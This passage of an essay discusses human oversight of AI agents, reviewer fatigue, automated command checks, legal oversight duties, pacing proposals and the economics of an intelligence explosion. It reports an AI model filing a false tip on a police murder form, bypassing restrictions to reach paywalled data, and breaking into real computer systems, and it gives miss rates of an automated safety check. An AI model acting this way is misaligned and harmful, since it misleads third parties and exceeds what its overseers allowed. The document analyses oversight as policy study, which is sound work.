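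The many recommended remedies include some that don't depend on the reviewer being alert. An organization can plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and give her a break or more training if she doesn't. It can rotate people between jobs, have them regularly do the task without AI, and choose reviewers who don't gain from approval. The reviewer can also write down her own answer before she sees the agent's. All of these take time, and a company that adopted agents to save time will be tempted to skip them. Users may resist too, since early evidence suggests that people like systems less when the design discourages overreliance on AI.

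### A false tip to the police

All these difficulties arise when someone is watching. Late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

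Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had marked Claude's tip as spam and never sent it to investigators. They didn't know where it had come from until Anthropic told them. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted the tip, and notified the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

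Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, and one more line doing so might have prevented the tip. A person could have ended the session in seconds, but only after seeing a reason to, and nobody was watching.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among several kinds of unintended action, including bypassing restrictions to reach paywalled data. The company says the cases had minimal real-world effects, but they are still useful evidence of how long it takes to notice such actions. A more harmful action that looked just as ordinary in the records could have gone unnoticed for as long.

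Anthropic's searches for more serious incidents had also been slow. Earlier in 2026 it found that Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were meant to be isolated but had been connected to the internet by a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a fourth, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. The wider search found no other incidents as serious as the first four.

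### Sampling, undoing and AI review

Random sampling seldom catches a single bad action, but it is better at finding repeated behavior. If an agent does something in 100 sessions and a reviewer reads a random 1 percent of all sessions, she has a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the agent does it in 300 sessions, the chance is about 95 percent. The police tip happened only once, so a small random sample would very probably have missed it. It would have been better to read every session in which the agent sent something to an outside website, provided someone had thought of that risk beforehand.

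Another response is to make actions reversible, which gives people more time to notice a mistake. The hydrologist's agent can keep every earlier version of its program, and an email system can hold outgoing messages for an hour. But many actions affect people who don't have to cooperate in undoing them. After Knight's trading error, the exchanges canceled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the loss on the rest. Some effects can't be fully undone by anyone. The owner of a leaked password can change it but can't make it secret again. Mistakes also get harder to reverse over time, because other people start to build on them.

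AI can do much of the checking itself. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check called auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the human testers approved. The testers blocked 13.6 percent. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total only to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode performed equally well in short and long sessions. It has also stopped real mistakes at Anthropic, including an attempt to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and deletions that would have destroyed training runs.

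The number of harmless commands a check blocks also matters, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include a block. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found that serious unintended harm was less than half as common in auto mode as under manual approval. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

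At an 11 percent miss rate, the check would let through 110 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, and faster agents could attempt more of them in a day. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with deliberately difficult examples, Anthropic reduced its miss rate on them from 12 to 7 percent. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve actions herself again.

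This arrangement gives people a more realistic job. They write the rules, read the few cases that reach them, and test the checker with planted faults. But they no longer see most of what the agent does, and have to trust one AI system's account of another. If both systems miss the same kind of error, the user may not notice it either.

### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. That category includes many systems for hiring, credit and policing, but most coding agents probably fall outside it. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse what it does, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions.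 For some systems that identify people from a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The article's requirements for what a person must be able to do are sensible, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of decisions per hour. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for barely addressing whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements each time they have to decide. Anthropic's testers could read and refuse each command, but they refused only about one in seven of the dangerous ones. A regulator who checked only for a "reject" button would have found nothing wrong. Regulators would learn more by requiring companies to plant errors and report how many their reviewers catch.

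### Slowing down on purpose

The remaining option is to make the system wait for people. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei opposes a general pause.

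A required wait before each new generation of AI would deliberately restore a bottleneck in development. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only about six new generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. This would firmly limit Good's intelligence explosion, at least for developers who obey the rule and for improvements large enough to count as a new generation. Within each generation, the agents would run as fast as before, and approving their actions would be no easier.

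The wait helps only if people use it to find things out. At the speed of Anthropic's searches in 2026, a 60-day wait would have been too short to discover the false police tip, and a 90-day wait too short to discover the January break-in. Both searches could have gone faster if staff had known what to look for, and a fixed deadline might encourage companies to start looking sooner.

Delay also postpones whatever good the next model would do, and a company that waits may fall behind its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules would end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Short delays may also achieve little. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks while its smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone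 dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

A company can't do much about its competitors' speed, but governments might be able to. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far the proposal lists subjects but sets no waiting period or other limit on speed. A firm duty to disclose incidents could still shorten delays like the one in Philadelphia, where the police had the false tip in their records for 81 days before anyone told them what it was.

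## Which roles people keep by necessity and which by choice

A legally required waiting period would keep people involved in AI development even if AI could do all the work. In other cases, people stay involved only because AI still does part of the work badly, and better AI would remove that reason.

A role can also stay with a person because handing it over would defeat its purpose, and neither better software nor a new law would change that. Software can translate French, but someone who wants to speak French with her grandchildren still has to learn it.

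| Role | Can AI do it? | May AI do it? | Would it be pointless for AI to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Yes within a task, less clearly for major aims | Often not without the consent of those affected | Yes, if people want to decide for themselves |
| Judging what matters | Partly, though nobody has an agreed score | Often not in courts or public spending | Yes, if the question is what someone enjoys |
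| Understanding results | It can explain them, but not understand them on someone's behalf | Yes | Yes, if the goal is for people to understand |
| Bearing responsibility | No, since it has no money of its own to pay damages | No | Yes, if victims want a person to answer to them |
| Supplying private knowledge | Only after someone shares it | Often not without consent | Rarely |
| Physical access | In some laboratories and factories | Usually, within safety rules | Rarely |

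### Aims, judgment and access

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that most AI systems for research still depend on objectives that people define. But people built the systems that way, so this doesn't prove that AI can't set aims. The agent in Karpathy's autoresearch sets itself a new small aim every five minutes, and a chatbot will propose a whole research program on request. Decisions that affect other people's lives are harder cases. An AI might predict accurately whether a town would benefit more from flood warnings or a new school, but the residents could still object that they weren't consulted.

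Judging what matters looks more like something AI can't do, but the lack of a formula for it doesn't rule out an AI judge. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experts have to judge how important a question is to patients, a field or society, because formal criteria can't fully capture it. Those experts also judge without a formula, as the officials at the Work Projects Administration did.

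AI is most clearly unable to take over a role when it lacks private knowledge or physical access, but these limits are also the most likely to be temporary. The hydrologist who remembers that the river gauge was moved has an advantage over AI until she writes it down. A patient who refuses to share her medical history with an AI is a different case, because the AI lacks her permission.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that in much of empirical science, claims are tested against nature through experiments and independent replication. Agents that only analyze existing data can produce many plausible but false findings. Experiments are therefore necessary, but a robot can run them if it can handle the equipment.

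### Whether science needs people to understand it

Natalie Hogg (2026) claims in *Agentic research is oxymoronic* that there is no science without human interpretation. Hogg, a postdoctoral researcher in astronomy at Cambridge, had used agents almost daily for eight months and found that they usually sped up "grunt work" such as debugging. But she objects to agents writing all or much of a paper, including the discussion of what its results mean.

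She starts from the Frascati Manual, an international guide to research statistics, which treats human input as inherent to creativity in research. She then argues that astronomers wouldn't accept a one-page paper that contained only a name and a new measurement of the Hubble parameter, the rate at which the universe expands. A number means little, she says, until someone relates it to other measurements and to past knowledge.

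Hogg doesn't think a human in the loop solves the problem. A researcher can delegate a calculation because she can verify the answer, but an interpretation has no ground truth to compare it with. Questioning an interpretation is itself a form of interpreting. Hogg argues that if the researcher can do that, she should do the interpreting herself, and if she can't, she can't honestly take responsibility for the result.

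The appeal to the manual settles only how to use the word "research". If an agent working alone found a cure for malaria, statisticians might have to classify the work as something else, but patients would still recover. The argument about responsibility is also incomplete, because judging an idea can be much easier than thinking of it. A supervisor can question a student's interpretation, become convinced and put her name to it, even if she would never have thought of it herself. Some interpretations can be tested, too. If an agent interprets a conflict between two measurements of the Hubble parameter as a sign of new physics, astronomers can look for other effects the new physics should have.

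A cure is also useful no matter who understands it. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Similarly, people who only want to use a theorem don't need to understand its proof. When OpenAI's models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, results that assumed it lost their support at once, before most computer scientists could follow the proof. But a mathematician who wanted to know *why* the hypothesis was false gained little until she understood the proof.

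Hogg allows for this reply, because she says that the means matter more than the ends "in astronomy, at least". Another astronomer, David W. Hogg, has given a reason why astronomy might be special, which *The machines are fine so is using them* (2026) summarizes as the claim that astrophysics has no clinical value, so its real product is people. The same post retells a parable in which two doctoral students produce identical papers, but Alice does the work herself while Bob outsources his thinking to an agent. If the papers are what matters, both had an equally good year, but if the aim was to train an astronomer, only Alice did. The post rejects this outlook as a mistake about the nature of science and the purpose of graduate education.

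The case for human understanding is therefore strongest where people do science in order to understand. In medicine, understanding is mostly useful for other things, such as predicting which patients a drug will harm, and AI may learn to do those as well.

Natalie Hogg's practical worry applies to every field. She predicts that papers nobody has interpreted will weaken the literature until researchers no longer trust it or one another. She wants journals to make authors declare that they interpreted the work themselves, and universities to offer contracts of at least four or five years so that young researchers feel less pressure to publish quickly. She considers a ban futile and doesn't want to punish anyone.

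### Responsibility as a matter of permission

Pope Leo XIV (2026) argued in an address to AI experts at the Vatican on October 30, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, that people must never delegate certain decisions. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. Someone whose name goes into a border control database, for example, risks becoming a mere data point. He encouraged governments to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons.

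He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity", in the English text that Marcus (2026) quotes with approval in *Report from the Vatican*. According to that text, the decisive question is what purpose AI should serve, not simply what it can do.

This argument is about what machines should be permitted to do, so it would still apply if a targeting program made fewer mistakes than the officers it replaced. Leo XIV also makes a claim about ability when he says that machines have no experiences and don't know from within what responsibility means. But someone who expects future AI to have experiences could still want a person to answer for a death.

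Making AI a legal person wouldn't automatically excuse its makers, since companies are legal persons and courts can sometimes hold their directors liable too. But it could still shield makers from some liability, as happens with shareholders, who can usually lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does.

Responsibility doesn't always require a person to take or approve the action. In many places, a dog's owner is liable for a bite she did nothing to cause, and lawmakers could likewise make a company liable for what its agents do, even if no one approves each action. Leo XIV asks for more than liability, since compensation after a wrongful killing is no substitute for oversight beforehand.

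The opposite arrangement, in which someone approves every action but can't judge any of them, is worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Mitchell and colleagues observe that AI companies, among others, tell users to double-check outputs but give them almost no means to do so effectively. Wu and colleagues hold that a reviewer has meaningful control only if she has the competence, time, information and authority to override the system. They would delegate more when a qualified person can inspect the output, when errors can be corrected before they do serious harm, and when little is at stake. Legal oversight duties can require a company to appoint a reviewer, but they don't ensure she has enough time.

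### Designing AI to keep people involved

When both a person and an AI can do a step and no rule assigns it, developers and users choose who does it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not rise with its capability. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, concludes that how much users direct the work depends on their own behavior and isn't fixed by the task.

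The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case for choosing augmentation in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to making pottery. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aircraft, because most economic progress since then has come from doing new things.

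The thought experiment is weaker against AI that can invent than against machines that only copy existing jobs, since a Daedalus with inventive machines might have had vaccines too. Brynjolfsson's other argument, about power, doesn't have this weakness. When machines replace workers, the workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. This is a trap because people without power can't easily change the arrangement. *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024) reports that he blames misaligned incentives among technologists, entrepreneurs and policymakers for the emphasis on replacing labor.

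Unger and Narayanan propose a technical program based on this preference. Most AI systems are "black boxes", which developers judge by their final output. A *white-box agent* would show its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it worked, so that a person could step in at any stage. Building one requires records of how people do a job as well as what they produce. A model trained only on finished Renaissance paintings can imitate the style, but it can't guide a painter through the sketches and revisions.

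Programming is unusual because public code repositories already record each step. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents had learned to write programs in the machine code that computers run. Programmers could use these programs but couldn't read or adapt them, so the agents would replace programmers instead of making them more capable. Unger and Narayanan think many other professions are heading for something similar.

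They also want agents fast enough for real-time interaction. They say that if a colleague leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question, you are at best delegating, no longer having a conversation. A quicker agent would let the hydrologist change direction before it had worked for an hour on a bad idea. It wouldn't shorten her ten minutes of reading, and a white-box agent could give her more to read. But a white-box agent would help her tell good answers from bad ones more reliably, and her review can improve the result only if she can do that.

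Records of how people work can also help developers replace those people. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records for automation. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that researchers are pursuing full autonomy too early, but says it is unclear whether its own proposals will lead to more collaboration or only supply training signals for autonomous models.

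### Competition and the slow step

But Gwern predicted that competition would favor companies that remove the slow human step. A company that prefers collaboration between people and AI may then have to follow its rivals or lose customers.

Unger and Narayanan attribute the emphasis on automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. They say that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration after automation disappointed them. If so, competition will sometimes favor companies that keep people involved. Unger and Narayanan want a bottom-up approach that works through the market.

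A simple calculation shows when that could happen. Suppose one company has a person check every job. It finishes 6 jobs a day, and 1 percent of them have a serious fault. Its rival drops the human check and finishes 60 a day, with serious faults in 5 percent. Each job earns $100. The rival makes more money unless each serious fault costs the company responsible more than about $1,800. If better AI cuts the rival's fault rate to 2 percent, that threshold rises to about $4,700.

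The answer to the objection therefore holds for work in which faults are expensive and people catch many of them, but it gets weaker as AI improves. It also assumes that the company pays for its faults. If customers or bystanders pay instead, the faster company wins at any fault rate its customers will tolerate. Strict liability could change which company wins without requiring anyone to check the work.

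In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) rely less on companies to arrive at human-AI collaboration on their own. They argue that market failures may lead to too little investment in AI that extends workers' judgment and skills, and they consider nine kinds of policy, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise.

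### When the AI calls on the person

Another design keeps the person involved but lets the AI run the work. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents people to an agent as something it can call, much like a search engine or a calculator. The agent divides up the task, does what it can, and asks the person for help at particular points.

The agent may call on a person for three reasons. The person may have a capability it lacks, such as creative judgment or the ability to act in the physical world. She may have information, such as her preferences. Or she may have authority, when a decision needs someone's permission or someone to take responsibility. Capability and most of the information are things AI lacks, while authority concerns what it isn't allowed to do. The framework has no separate category for work that a person wants to do for its own sake.

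Tang and colleagues tested the framework on 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips under constraints such as a budget and no repeat visits to a restaurant, and the other half wrote story outlines. Each participant did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary assistant that waited for instructions. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers varied which one participants used first.

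| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Human Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans, accuracy | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Story outlines, score from a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Story outlines, share of comparisons won with human raters | 37% | 61% |
| Mental effort reported by story writers | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Travel planners also reported less effort with Human Tool, but the difference could be due to chance. The system mostly called on people for important choices rather than routine confirmations, and one participant said it asked "at the right time".

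The study is small, and GPT-4o was already an old model in 2026. Tang and colleagues also designed Human Tool to encourage its users, guide them step by step and joke with them, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from letting the AI lead. The results are evidence that people and AI can do better together when the AI coordinates the work. But the study didn't test the AI alone, so we can't tell whether the people added anything.

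It is also unclear whether these participants were still tool users. When a participant planned a trip, her preferences shaped the plan and she read the result, but the agent decided what to do next and when to ask her. This reverses the roles in Engelbart's example, where the architect directed the clerk.

Tang and colleagues reply that "tool" describes only how the system coordinates the work, and that people remain "the ultimate locus of value" because the system exists to satisfy them. The participant is then something like an architect's client, who can get exactly the house she wants without having designed it. Some participants said they felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to give people clearer control.

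### Setting the aim once or steering throughout

People have more influence over an agent's work if they make choices while it is under way, just as a client who visits a building site every week has more influence over the house than one who returns when it is finished. Suppose a hydrologist asks an agent for a report on flood risk, and her request leaves open 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include small streams. Over a million reports would fit her request. If she makes five of the choices herself, about 33,000 remain. If she waits and picks the better of two finished reports, she makes only one choice, between two reports that the agent selected from the million.

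The number of choices is only a rough guide to influence, because one decision about which neighborhoods to cover could matter more than the other 19 together. A better test is whether the report would have come out differently if someone with other priorities had been in her place. By that test, a person who approves 50 harmless commands may have no influence, while one who tells the agent at the start to count errors on flood days ten times as heavily may have a great deal.

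Setting the aim once can be enough if the aim is precise. Sogge's statement of the local smoothing conjecture defined what would count as a proof 35 years later, though not how the proof would work. Most requests are much vaguer. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* warns that agents that don't fully share people's taste and unwritten knowledge will make small decisions that depart from what people value, and that these will compound over a long run. It recommends that people guide the work as it proceeds, and argues that calling them a bottleneck makes it easier to remove them.

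The hydrologist may still sign the flood report and answer for it in public. But if she wrote a one-line request, didn't notice that the agent had chosen the neighborhoods, and approved the finished draft, she is the user mainly in name.

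## What removing the human bottleneck implies for the headroom of AI

Laws and preferences can keep people involved in the work, but they don't settle how far AI could go without them. The argument that it could go very far has four steps:

1. Human brains are slow and small compared with what electronic hardware allows.
2. Culture makes up for this by adding people, memory and time.
3. None of these additions speeds up a single chain of thought, and large groups lose more and more effort to coordination.
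4. An AI system that never waits for a person can gain speed, extra copies and shared memory all at once.

If all four hold, there is much more headroom than the achievements of people with tools suggest.

### Slow signals and small skulls

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared brains with electronic hardware in *Superintelligence* (2014). A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about 2 billion cycles, 10 million times as many. Nerve fibers carry signals at 120 meters a second at most, and light in an optical cable travels more than a million times as fast. In five milliseconds, a nerve signal can travel 60 centimeters and light in a cable about 1,000 kilometers, so delays between distant parts would slow a much larger brain but not a data center. Human brains have somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, and people can keep only four or five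 items in mind at once.

The comparison is sound for hardware, but it exaggerates how much faster a machine can think. As Good pointed out, brains do a great deal in parallel. A person can recognize a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only about 100 neuron firings in a row, yet a program may need billions of operations to do the same. The speed of current language models is a better guide. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 38 times as fast as a fast typist, which is a large advantage but far less than 10 million times.

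Speed is also different from ability. Someone who has never heard of calculus probably wouldn't invent it in a weekend, even if they thought so fast that the weekend felt like a year. Bostrom's figures are good evidence that physics allows minds to be faster and larger than ours, but we can't learn from them how to build a better one.

### What culture adds and what it costs

Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's last theorem, mostly working alone. He inherited from culture more than 300 years of other people's mathematics and a way to keep his own notes. But many of his ideas depended on earlier ones, so he had to work them out in order, and 84 assistants could not have done those 84 months of work in one month.

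Culture can shorten a chain of thought, though. Norman's digit game is hard to play in one's head but easy once the players have arranged the digits in a square, and decimal numerals similarly simplified multiplication. Better notation can therefore speed up an individual's thinking by reducing the number of steps, without making each one faster. The argument needs only this claim, not the stronger one that culture never speeds up an individual's thinking. AI can use the same notation, so it benefits too.

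Adding people to a project also makes it harder to coordinate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that the communication burden grows with the square of the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. Managers avoid most of those conversations by dividing the work, but someone has to divide it well.

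*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner et al., 2026) calculates a related loss of research effort. Each researcher in the model has a level of knowledge. At random moments, a researcher either moves up one level by discovering something or catches up with a colleague at a higher level. Even if everyone always knows who is ahead, a community of *N* researchers advances only about √(2*N*/π) times as fast as a lone researcher. That is about 8 times as fast for a community of 100, and 80 times for a community of 10,000. In the larger community, only about 1 percent of actions are discoveries, and the rest are spent catching up.

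Progress is even slower if nobody knows who is ahead and each researcher learns from a random colleague. By the model's formula, a community of any size then advances less than one and a half times as fast as one person working alone. Real science does better because researchers specialize, whereas everyone in the model climbs the same ladder. But Nunn and colleagues cite evidence that fields with more researchers progress more slowly per researcher.

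AI should be compared with what a whole field of people has achieved with its tools, rather than with one unaided brain, which libraries and institutions surpassed long ago. In mathematics, AI has already exceeded that standard on some problems. Specialists had worked on the local smoothing conjecture since 1991, with computers, journals and one another's help, and OpenAI's models proved it. The comparison is imperfect because only a small part of the profession ever worked on that problem, but it is hard to maintain that culture had already used up the headroom there.

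### Speed, copies and shared memory together

A company that trains one AI that is a good researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches that level at about today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft contributed to the paper, as did several academic critics of the race to build such systems.

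If copies of an AI all think alike, they are less useful than the same number of different people. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success. A hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, but a hundred identical attempts still have a 1 percent chance. Varying the instructions and adding randomness helps, but probably doesn't produce as much variety as a hundred people with different educations.

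Shared memory is the weakest part of the fourth step. Every copy of a model starts with what the model learned in training, whereas each human student has to learn algebra from scratch. But when two copies learn different things during a day's work, engineers have no reliable way to merge what they learned. The copies mostly leave each other written notes. They read much faster than people do, so catching up takes them less time than it takes the researchers in the ladder model, but they still have to read the notes.

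The combination has nevertheless produced results. Physical Superintelligence ran many copies of one model and had its proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Adding mathematicians would not have let a human team do in three days what had taken the field nearly two decades.

One objection is that a model trained on human writing may be unable to move beyond human ideas. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this possible limit the "abstraction barrier". AlphaGo Zero had no such barrier because it learned from its own games. Systems that practice on problems with an automatic checker can also learn from their own attempts. The barrier is more likely to matter in fields such as history or ethics, where models have to learn mostly from human writing.

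### When thinking is cheap and experiments are not

Taking people out of the loop removes one bottleneck, and the next slowest step then sets the pace. Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow AI research even if AI did the thinking:

- Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.
- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- Some tasks may resist automation.
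- Some processes take a long time whoever is in charge. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a developer that trained one model after another could finish about four a year.

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for computers, so unlimited thinking would not produce an enormous speedup.

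Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The version most often applied to AI research has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, and *L* is research labor from people or AI systems. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of computing relative to labor. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimizing company will use about σ percent more computing per researcher.

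When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^γ × L^(1 − γ). More labor always raises output, but by less each time. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of computing limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no such limit.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and a laboratory starts with one unit of each. It then gets 100 times the labor and no more computing:

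| Elasticity, σ | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.83 | 5.9 | 29 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

The row for 0.5 gives the same result as Amdahl's law for a task that is half thinking and half experiment. Changing only the elasticity raises the speedup from 2 to 10, so AI research does a decade's work in a year instead of only two years' work.

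### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies responded by using far more computing per employee. This suggests that computing and researchers are good substitutes. On this reading, σ is about 2.58.

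Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ by counting experiments instead of computing power. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to the size of the newest models. Those models grew so quickly that a full-size test became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. The resulting estimate is about −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

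The two readings cover the same companies and years. They differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much a laboratory can learn from small experiments. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, clever researchers can save computing power by designing better small experiments. If they don't, researchers can't make up for the lack of a large cluster, however clever they are.

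The data don't show which reading is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used to train released models. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, but the pessimistic reading depends on that number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio had stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The optimistic figure is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu priced computing in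 another way.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and reports that comparable growth models use 0.5 to 0.67. This σ measures something different from the two earlier estimates, namely how easily the research tasks that AI can do make up for those that only people can do. Economists chose such values based on studies of machines and workers in the economy as a whole, not on measurements of AI research.

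Tadepalli's model does give a useful formula for what a remaining human step would cost. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them, *L* human researchers can produce at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks. If σ is 0, so that every task is needed in a fixed proportion, the ceiling is 10 times what the people could produce alone, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times, and if σ is 0.61, it is about 370 times. The ceiling is higher when σ is higher because a laboratory can then partly make up for scarce human judgment with more machine work, for instance by trying ten ideas instead of choosing the best one. If there is some way to work around a human step, that step limits progress less than Amdahl's law implies. But there is still a limit as long as people have to do any of the tasks.

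### Whether AI research could speed itself up

Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, so how efficiently it runs determines how many AI researchers those computers can support. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. More efficient AI means more researchers, but the next doubling of efficiency also takes more research than the last.

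If *r* is 1, these effects cancel out and progress continues at a steady pace. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months. If *r* is 0.8, the next two take 14.3 and 17 months, and progress keeps slowing. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

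Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with either outcome. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't a probability, because the inputs cover the range of published estimates and the model leaves out experimental computing. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI takes over the last human tasks or chooses research directions better than the best people do. These omissions bias the result in opposite directions.

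Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15 percent, a threshold that companies could check. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on this measure of capability. Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, or about 9 percent a point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

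The calculation is already somewhat out of date. METR later polled staff informally, and they estimated their speedup at 12 times. If the rise from 4 to 12 was real and took fewer than about seven further points, the more recent gain per point was above 15 percent. Neither poll is reliable enough to confirm this, and faster staff do not raise total research productivity by the same factor.

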